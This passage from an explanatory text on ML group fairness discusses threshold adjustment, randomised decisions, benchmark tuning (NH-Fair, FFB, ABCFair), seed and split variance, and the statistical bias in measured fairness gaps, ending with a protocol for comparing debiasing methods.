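It may still be possible to adjust the output when the group is unknown at decision time. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) covers this case, as well as tasks with more than two classes. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for adjusting thresholds, trains a second classifier to infer the group and sets a cut-off for each inferred group. For neural networks, it can merge the two classifiers into one with the same structure as the original. The merged network doesn't need anyone's group as an input, but it still changes people's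 scores according to their inferred group. Delaney and colleagues call this a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons.

### Images and text

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. Because neural networks for images and text often show no gap on their training data, Delaney and colleagues choose cut-offs on separate validation data. The same problem can occur with tabular data. When Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult census data with a Fairlearn constraint, the TPR gap was zero on the training data and 8.8 points on the test data. With cut-offs chosen on validation data, the test gap was 1.1 points and accuracy was the same.

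They then compared methods on CelebA's photographs, using the same network and training process for each, so no method had a better base model. The table gives averages for labels whose meaning depends on gender and for labels that annotators applied inconsistently. Domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final layer, had the smallest gap of the rival methods.

| Method | Accuracy, gender-dependent labels | TPR gap | Accuracy, inconsistent labels | TPR gap |
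|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7 | 26.4 | 83.0 | 21.9 |
| Domain-independent training | 85.6 | 6.5 | 82.3 | 17.2 |
| Adjusted cut-offs, inferred groups | 85.8 | 3.9 | 82.1 | 2.4 |

Adjusted cut-offs did clearly better on the first set of labels. On the second, they left a much smaller gap at almost the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the approach works on images, but for equal opportunity rather than equalised odds, because the cut-offs targeted only the TPR gap. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their standard method is not the best possible for equalised odds. The comparison also depends on how well the ordinary network is tuned, since careful tuning makes it much more competitive on images.

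The results on text are weaker. Delaney and colleagues tested hate speech detection on Twitter posts, with two gender groups, and toxic comment detection on the Jigsaw dataset, with three religious groups. They required a TPR gap below 5 points on validation data and chose the cut-offs to maximise accuracy, balanced accuracy or the F1-score.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, Twitter | TPR gap | Balanced accuracy, Jigsaw | TPR gap |
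|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 63.2 | 21.4 | 74.8 | 7.3 |
| Training with a demographic parity penalty | 61.7 | 17.9 | 69.2 | 3.7 |
| Training with an equal opportunity penalty | 59.6 | 13.2 | 68.8 | 4.6 |
| Adjusted for accuracy | 60.7 | 8.5 | 60.5 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted for F1 | 69.1 | 2.1 | 69.5 | 3.8 |
| Adjusted for balanced accuracy | 71.2 | 7.3 | 74.2 | 4.8 |

On Twitter, the last two versions beat both penalties, although one missed the five-point target on the test data. On Jigsaw, the version adjusted for F1 did about as well as training with a demographic parity penalty. The version adjusted for accuracy had the smallest gap there and raised accuracy from 75.0% to 89.2%. But its balanced accuracy fell by 14 points, because it had moved towards always predicting the more common class.

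Delaney and colleagues suspected that the results were weaker because a person's group is hard to infer from a short text and because the datasets contain few positive cases. Using the recorded groups instead of inferred ones did not reliably improve the results, so they blamed the shortage of positive cases.

### Comparing methods that flip coins with methods that don't

Part of threshold adjustment's advantage can come from randomisation. Randomising decisions can greatly improve accuracy when a classifier must meet a fairness requirement. Without such a requirement it never does, because the most accurate classifier picks the more likely label for each person. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example in which the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity are "always yes" and "always no",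 which are both wrong half the time. A classifier that accepts a random half of one group and the more promising half of the other has an error rate of 37.5%.

Equalised odds is even harder to satisfy without randomising. Tang and Zhang show that a deterministic classifier can do it only if it accepts exactly the same share of qualified people in each group, and exactly the same share of unqualified people. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, and Tang and Zhang describe the conditions as restrictive. With randomisation, under mild assumptions, any informative classifier can be turned into one that satisfies equalised odds and is still informative. Small samples are a further obstacle for deterministic classifiers. Woodworth and colleagues point out that if one group has two qualified people and another has three, the only TPRs such a classifier can give both groups are 0 and 1.

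The next table shows what the ordinary model in the running example can achieve with one fixed cut-off per group, and how accurate it would be with coin flips at the same gap.

| Bands accepted | Larger gap | Accuracy, fixed cut-offs | Accuracy, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both groups | 0.03 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| High in A, high and middle in B | 0.10 | 0.783 | 0.808 |
| High and middle in both groups | 0.20 | 0.820 | 0.820 |

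The only pairs of fixed cut-offs that close the gap completely are those that accept everyone or nobody. Real scores have many more than three values, so the loss from not randomising is usually smaller. Allowing some slack also helps, and in one of Cruz and Hardt's illustrations, a slack of 0.05 removes the need to randomise.

Whether coin flips are acceptable is a separate question. Small and colleagues examine the standard randomised rule on US credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 have the same 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has, and no black applicant has a 50% chance.

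Small and colleagues replace the fixed probability with a curve that rises smoothly between the two cut-offs. The applicant scoring 49.5 then has between 2.6 and 5.25 times the chance of the one scoring 25, depending on the curve, while accuracy and the equalised odds gap barely change. This removes the sudden jumps in people's chances, but decisions between the cut-offs are still random. Agarwal and Deshpande mention the related drawback that someone who applies again may get a different answer.

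If an organisation can't accept randomised decisions, the fair comparison is between deterministic methods and fixed cut-offs. This changes the result for the rival in the running example. Threshold adjustment beat it by 1.3 points at a slack of 0.05, but only by randomising decisions for group A's middle band. With fixed cut-offs, the classifier the developer delivered is already the best that the rival's scores allow at that slack.

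## Tuning, repeated runs and sampling error

Two methods with the same base model and the same slack can still score differently for reasons unrelated to debiasing. One team may have searched its method's settings more thoroughly, or the test data may suit one method by chance. Trying more settings also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Suppose every setting of two methods leaves a true TPR gap of 0.10, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. A developer who tries five settings and keeps the smallest measured gap will report about 0.065 on average, while one who tries 100 will report about 0.025. On new data, both gaps would average about 0.10.

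Dai and colleagues showed that equally accurate models can differ widely in fairness, so some gains from searching are real. An evaluator therefore has to search equally hard for every method, including the ordinary model.

### Tuning the baseline as carefully as its rivals

Tan and colleagues built their NH-Fair benchmark around this problem. It includes seven image datasets and 13 debiasing methods. CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and Facet contain photographs of people, HAM10000 and Fitz17k images of skin disease, and Waterbirds images of birds. The methods include changes to the training images, resampling, separate classifiers for each group, fairness penalties and adjusted cut-offs.

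Tan and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained network. They ran an automated search of 100 to 200 trials for each method on each dataset, covering the learning rate, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network's parameters) and the method's own settings. They then averaged five runs. The whole benchmark took over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Tan and colleagues also ran a hyperparameter search for the ordinary model. From its trials, they chose the model whose two group accuracies were closest to the best accuracy they had seen for each group. The choice of optimiser mattered a lot. SGD worked better on CelebA and Adam worked better on Fitz17k, so a benchmark that fixes the optimiser favours the methods that suit it. Batch size and network depth mattered less.

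Tan and colleagues conclude that most debiasing methods don't reliably beat a tuned baseline when both performance and fairness count. The table shows the baseline and three methods, two of which (GapReg and MCDP) add a fairness penalty to the training loss. Each cell gives accuracy (or AUC for the two skin datasets), then the equalised odds score, where 100 means no gap.

| Dataset | Tuned baseline | RandAugment | GapReg | MCDP |
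|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.57 / 81.91 | 86.72 / 81.73 | 85.62 / 93.94 | 80.26 / 89.63 |
| UTKFace | 92.75 / 97.62 | 93.19 / 97.62 | 92.53 / 98.10 | 92.49 / 98.04 |
| FairFace | 66.76 / 96.22 | 68.37 / 96.14 | 65.02 / 96.15 | 66.06 / 97.85 |
| Facet | 67.55 / 96.47 | 67.83 / 96.68 | 67.01 / 98.92 | 67.91 / 98.23 |
| HAM10000 | 88.35 / 86.79 | 89.09 / 88.43 | 84.97 / 98.15 | 82.96 / 99.52 |
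| Fitz17k | 89.74 / 94.92 | 91.29 / 95.61 | 89.59 / 95.47 | 91.65 / 95.68 |
| Waterbirds | 85.63 / 66.53 | 86.09 / 68.99 | 86.45 / 87.48 | 85.98 / 72.97 |

RandAugment, a form of data augmentation, improved performance on all seven datasets. Tan and colleagues recommend trying augmentation before specialised debiasing methods, which is sensible because it takes little extra compute and rarely does harm. But its effect on fairness was modest. The equalised odds score rose on four datasets, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on two, while the accuracy gap between groups widened on five.

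The penalty methods did better on equalised odds than the overall conclusion suggests. On CelebA, GapReg cut the mean gap from 18.1 points to 6.1 and lost one point of accuracy. NH-Fair chose each method's settings by group accuracy, using the four zones described earlier, so the benchmark doesn't show how well these methods would do if tuned for equalised odds. MCDP scored 99.52 on HAM10000, but about 86% of those lesions are benign, and a model that answered "benign" for nearly every lesion would score about as well.

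### What the rank tests can detect

To check whether the differences between methods could be due to chance, Tan and colleagues used two tests based on ranks. They ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged each method's ranks. The Friedman test asks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. The Nemenyi test then compares pairs of methods. It counts a difference as significant only if the two average ranks are at least this far apart:

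critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q depends on k and the significance level. Tan and colleagues left out one method that couldn't handle FairFace's seven classes. That leaves 13 including the baseline, for which q is about 3.31 at the 5% level. With seven datasets, the critical difference is about 6.9 places, more than half the length of the ranking.

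Ranked by the published averages for equalised odds, MCDP has a mean rank of 2.6 and the baseline 7.5. The difference of 4.9 isn't significant, although MCDP had the smaller gap on every dataset. If the two were equally good, the chance that one of them would have the smaller gap on all seven datasets is 1 in 64, though such a streak is less surprising when 12 methods are compared against the baseline. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the two are equally good, because seven datasets are too few to separate 13 methods unless the differences are very consistent.

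### Why birds are a poor test

Waterbirds is a dataset of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the groups are the two backgrounds. Fairness researchers often use the dataset because a model can learn to rely on the background, much as it might rely on a person's group.

Tan and colleagues warn that this shortcut may be easier to remove than real disparities between people, and their results support this. On Waterbirds, 10 of the 13 methods beat the baseline on both accuracy and equalised odds. On the six datasets about people, methods did so in only 13 of 77 cases, and never on CelebA, UTKFace or FairFace. A paper that relied mainly on Waterbirds would make debiasing look much easier than it is.

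### How other benchmarks differ

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) had already reached a similar conclusion about medical images in *MEDFAIR*. They compared 11 algorithms on ten datasets and found no significant improvement in fairness over ordinary training. The rule for selecting models could make a significant difference, as in the BIOS study.

In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 tabular and image datasets to test debiasing methods that act during training. They standardised the data preparation because earlier papers had reported accuracies on the Adult census data that differed by up to 17 percentage points. They also checked whether each dataset had a stable gap to correct by running ten trials with new splits and random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). On Adult, the ordinary model's equalised odds gap between women and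 men was 14.2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1. On the German credit data, the gap was 14.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.6, and they advise against using that dataset.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) focuses on whether methods are solving the same problem. Some methods accept only two groups, some target demographic parity, and some produce scores while others produce decisions. The benchmark compares ten methods under matching versions of the task. Besides five large census datasets, it includes one of 856 pupils that has both people's predictions of how the pupils would do at school and their actual results. The methods train on the predictions, which are probably biased, and are scored against the actual results. This partly addresses the problem of biased labels, though the dataset is small.

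Tan and colleagues criticise FFB for too little tuning and for leaving out recent methods, and ABCFair for using fixed settings. These are valid objections to a ranking of methods. But NH-Fair covers only images, so its findings don't replace evidence from tabular data, where the penalties and cut-offs may behave differently.

The broadest evidence for tabular data comes from *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025). It combined 44 datasets with different protected attributes to create 136 scenarios. Seven debiasing methods and ordinary logistic regression were run on each scenario with five seeds and splits, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, so one that does best on a few familiar datasets may not do best on others. Many changes in the scores were no larger than 0.01. One influential factor was how well the other features predicted a person's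 group.

### Repeating the experiment on new splits

Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning about single experiments in *Debiasing classifiers*. They ran nine experiments on datasets such as Adult, COMPAS and German credit, using random forests and three debiasing methods: reweighing, the equalised odds post-processing rule and a generalised version of that rule. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times with new divisions, which gave 100 train–test splits for each dataset.

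Fairness on new data often barely changed, and on many splits it got worse. In four of the nine experiments, no method reached the fairness target. The same method could improve fairness on one split and worsen it on another. The uncertainty in the fairness score was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

The choice of metric explains some of the failures more simply than poor generalisation does. Only three of the nine experiments scored false positive or false negative rates. The others scored measures such as predictive parity, which requires that accepted people are equally likely to be qualified in each group and can conflict with equalised odds. Agrawal and colleagues also left all the forest's settings at their defaults. They give stronger evidence that results vary between splits than that debiasing doesn't work.

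They explain the variation as a trade-off between bias and variance. Here "bias" means the unfairness that the method is trying to remove, and "variance" means how much a result changes from sample to sample. Suppose we score a classifier by w × error + (1 − w) × gap. Agrawal and colleagues show that the variance of this score includes a term for each group that is proportional to

(1 − w)² × variance of the group's outcomes / group's share of the data.

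This term is larger when fairness has more weight or the group is smaller. If the variances are equal, the term for a group with 10% of the data is five times the term for a group with 50%. In a simulation with 20,000 cases, the fairness score varied more as the protected group became rarer, as the theorem predicts. The theorem treats the classifier as fixed, so it applies to noise in measuring fairness and doesn't prove that debiasing makes training less stable.

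Agrawal and colleagues suggest partial debiasing, which applies a method at less than full strength. For the post-processing rule in the running example, half strength means reversing half as many decisions in each group, which leaves an expected TPR gap of 0.10. This can help on new data because a rule fitted to one sample also fits the chance variation in that sample, and a weaker rule fits less of it. Partial debiasing gave a fairer classifier than full debiasing in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method.

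In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of change in the data. They inferred which variables influence which in a dataset, then generated similar datasets from slightly different versions of that structure. For the Adult data, one version might have gender influencing occupation and another might have occupation influencing gender. They then searched for two such datasets on which the same debiasing method had clearly different effects.

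Two post-processing methods were tested on 15 combinations of dataset and model. Threshold Optimizer, which follows Hardt and colleagues' approach, was robust in five, and Calibrated Equalized Odds was robust in two. With logistic regression, Threshold Optimizer widened the equal opportunity difference by 0.27 on one dataset resembling Adult and reduced it by 0.10 on another.

These counts cover the worst cases found by a deliberate search, so an organisation can't use them to estimate how often post-processing will fail on its own new data. A method can also be robust without being effective. In the cases that Monjezi and colleagues single out as robust, the method changed the equal opportunity difference by at most 0.03 in either direction.

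### When only the seed changes

Results can vary even when the data stay the same. A neural network's random seed affects the order of the training examples, among other things. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that this order was the main source of variation in fairness between training runs. The model's predictions are less certain for people from under-represented groups, so the last few batches of examples can change many of its decisions about them.

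Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured how much speech recognition results vary between training seeds. They used word error rates rather than equalised odds, but the statistical problem is the same. They trained a model with six seeds and tested it on speakers from different ethnic groups. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

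Ordinary validation would have missed the problem, because the six models' error rates on speech similar to the training data differed by only 0.04 points. More test data wouldn't have solved it either. In a related test on accents, Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. The interval for one run became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more diverse reduced the effect.

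They also give a rule for comparing two systems that were each trained only once. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference must exceed 2.77σ, which is 1.96 × √2 × σ. For example, if the TPR gap had a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, two single runs would have to differ by more than 0.08.

Using the same seeds and splits for both methods can remove much of this variation. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* gives results for three seeds of a logistic regression, measured while an attacker tampers with the inputs. The table compares ordinary training with training that includes both simulated attacks and a fairness limit. The TPR differences are signed and given in percentage points.

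| Seed | Ordinary training | Training with attacks and a fairness limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.50 | −6.49 | −16.99 |
| 1 | +19.43 | +3.05 | −16.38 |
| 2 | +12.02 | −4.78 | −16.80 |

Each column of results varies by more than eight points, but the change from one method to the other varies by only 0.6. An evaluator who compared the two columns without matching the seeds would greatly overestimate the uncertainty in that change. Taking absolute values before calculating the change also hides its consistency, because the gap then seems to shrink by 4.0, 16.4 and 7.2 points. Evaluators should therefore keep the signs of the TPR and FPR differences while they analyse runs. The signed average odds difference is still flawed, because it lets the two kinds of error cancel.

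Some methods don't depend on their seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a post-processing pipeline that changed exactly 706 predictions when correcting for residency in each of 20 runs with different seeds. But those runs all used the same data, so we can't tell from them how the results would change with different people.

### How precise is the gap in the running example?

The ordinary model's TPRs are 0.80 for 500 qualified people in A and 0.60 for 200 in B. The standard error of the difference is

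√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/200) = 0.039.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.08, so the data are consistent with a true gap between 0.12 and 0.28. Group B contributes almost four-fifths of the variance because it has fewer qualified people.

Developers who train a model on this dataset usually hold out only part of it for testing. The table compares the full dataset with a 20% test set.

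| | All 2,000 applicants | Test set of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in A and B | 500 and 200 | 100 and 40 |
| 95% margin for the TPR gap of 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 95% margin for the FPR gap of 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Average apparent TPR gap if both true rates are 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With 400 test applicants, the interval for the TPR gap runs from 0.03 to 0.37. A method that halves the gap could easily appear to remove it, or to do nothing.

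Pass/fail thresholds are unreliable for the same reason. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) checked selection rates on the COMPAS and Adult data over 20 random splits, counting any difference beyond 0.1 as a violation. For one small group, this test found a violation on roughly half the splits. Intervals that accounted for the group's size gave the same result on every split in that case, but not in all of the paper's examples.

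Repeating the split many times shows how much a result depends on the split, but it can't replace data on more people. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 random test sets of 400 from the same 2,000 people and treats the results as independent. The margin for the average gap would appear to be below 0.02, but the uncertainty about the wider population is still about 0.08, because the evaluator still has data on only 200 qualified people from B. Training sets overlap too. In their zero-sum study, Chen and colleagues used 20 random splits with 70% of the data for training, so any two training sets shared about 70% of their members.

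### Why a small gap looks larger than it is

The last row of the table also shows that the absolute TPR gap is above zero on average even when the true gap is zero. If both groups have a true TPR of 0.70, the measured difference is positive in some test sets and negative in others, and averages zero. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so these errors no longer cancel. If the error is roughly normal, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. With 100 and 40 qualified people in the two groups, the standard error is 0.086, so the average absolute gap is about 0.07.

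The effect is much weaker when the true gap is large, because chance rarely reverses its sign. In the same test set, a true gap of 0.20 is measured as about 0.20 on average, but a true gap of 0.05 is measured as about 0.08. This makes good debiasing methods look worse than they are. A method that removes the whole 0.20 gap would seem to leave about a third of it, and would look almost the same as one that leaves a true gap of 0.05.

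The German credit result from FFB may be largely due to chance. The ordinary model's equal opportunity gap was only 2.7 points, so most of its 14.5-point equalised odds gap must come from the difference in FPR. The dataset has 1,000 people, of whom about 310 are women and 300 have bad credit. If the test set held a fifth of the data, it would contain only about 20 women with bad credit. The published accuracy and F1-score imply an FPR of about 0.5. With so few women and that FPR, chance alone would produce an average FPR gap of about 11 points.

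The upward bias grows with the number of groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that it affects all the common summaries, including the highest rate minus the lowest. In one of the paper's simulations, 100 groups of 50 people each all have a true rate of 0.80, yet the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 0.28. A model can therefore look less fair on whichever of two protected attributes has more groups, even if the true disparities are equal.

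Lum and colleagues propose a correction based on the variance of the rates between groups. They calculate the ordinary variance and subtract the average squared standard error, treating any negative result as zero. With two groups, this amounts to

corrected gap² = measured gap² − standard error².

For the TPR gap of 0.20 in the test set of 400, the corrected value is √(0.0400 − 0.0076), or 0.18. If both groups had a true rate of 0.70, a measured gap of 0.07 would be corrected to zero.

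Intervals need a further correction. A bootstrap repeatedly samples the test data with replacement and recalculates the score each time. This resampling adds noise to that already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much. In 1,000 simulations with equal true rates, neither the usual 95% bootstrap interval nor the interval with the single correction ever contained the correct value of zero. The interval with the double correction contained it more than 99% of the time.

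For a standard classifier on the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero, so equal rates remained possible. The oldest age group made up just 0.1% of the test set. With only two groups, an evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by calculating an interval for the signed difference.

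The upward bias might also explain part of a result in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which tested eight debiasing methods based on large language models on the Adult data. The equal opportunity difference was on average 50% larger, and the average odds difference 36% larger, on random test sets than on balanced ones. A fixed classifier's true TPR and FPR shouldn't depend on how many people of each kind are in the test set. But random samples of Adult contain fewer high earners from the smaller groups, which makes the measured gaps noisier and so larger.

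### A protocol for comparing methods

A comparison can deal with most of these problems if the evaluator plans it before seeing any results:

1. Fix the datasets, the fairness metric, the permitted gap or loss of performance, and the rule for selecting a model. The evaluator should also state the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) offers a Bayesian method that estimates the difference between two algorithms and lets users set such a range.

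2. Give every method, including the ordinary model, the same number of trials and the same choice of optimisers and base models. Methods can take very different amounts of time per trial, so the report should give the computing time as well. The evaluator should choose all settings and cut-offs on validation data, then use the test data once.

3. Run all the methods on the same splits with the same seeds. A pilot with five or six seeds gives a rough estimate of the variation between runs, and so of how many runs the full comparison needs. Ginjala and colleagues found that this number changed by more than a factor of two with the amount of training data, so an estimate from another project isn't a safe guide.

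4. Calculate an interval for the difference between methods, not just one for each method. To do this with a bootstrap, the evaluator resamples people within each group and label, and keeps all the methods' decisions about a person together. Suppose two methods disagree about 10% of the qualified people in each group, equally often in each direction. With the test set of 400, the margin for the difference between their signed TPR gaps is about 0.12. If the evaluator had tested them on separate samples of that size, it would be about 0.24.

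5. Use several datasets about people, and report the result for each one. When testing whether a method wins in general, the evaluator should count each dataset once, however many splits it provides.

Even with pairing, detecting small differences requires a lot of data. To reduce the margin in the fourth step to 0.02, the organisation would need about 1,350 qualified people from group B in its test set, which means about 13,500 test applicants in all. If the true difference between the two methods were exactly 0.02, a test of that size would still fail to detect it about half the time.
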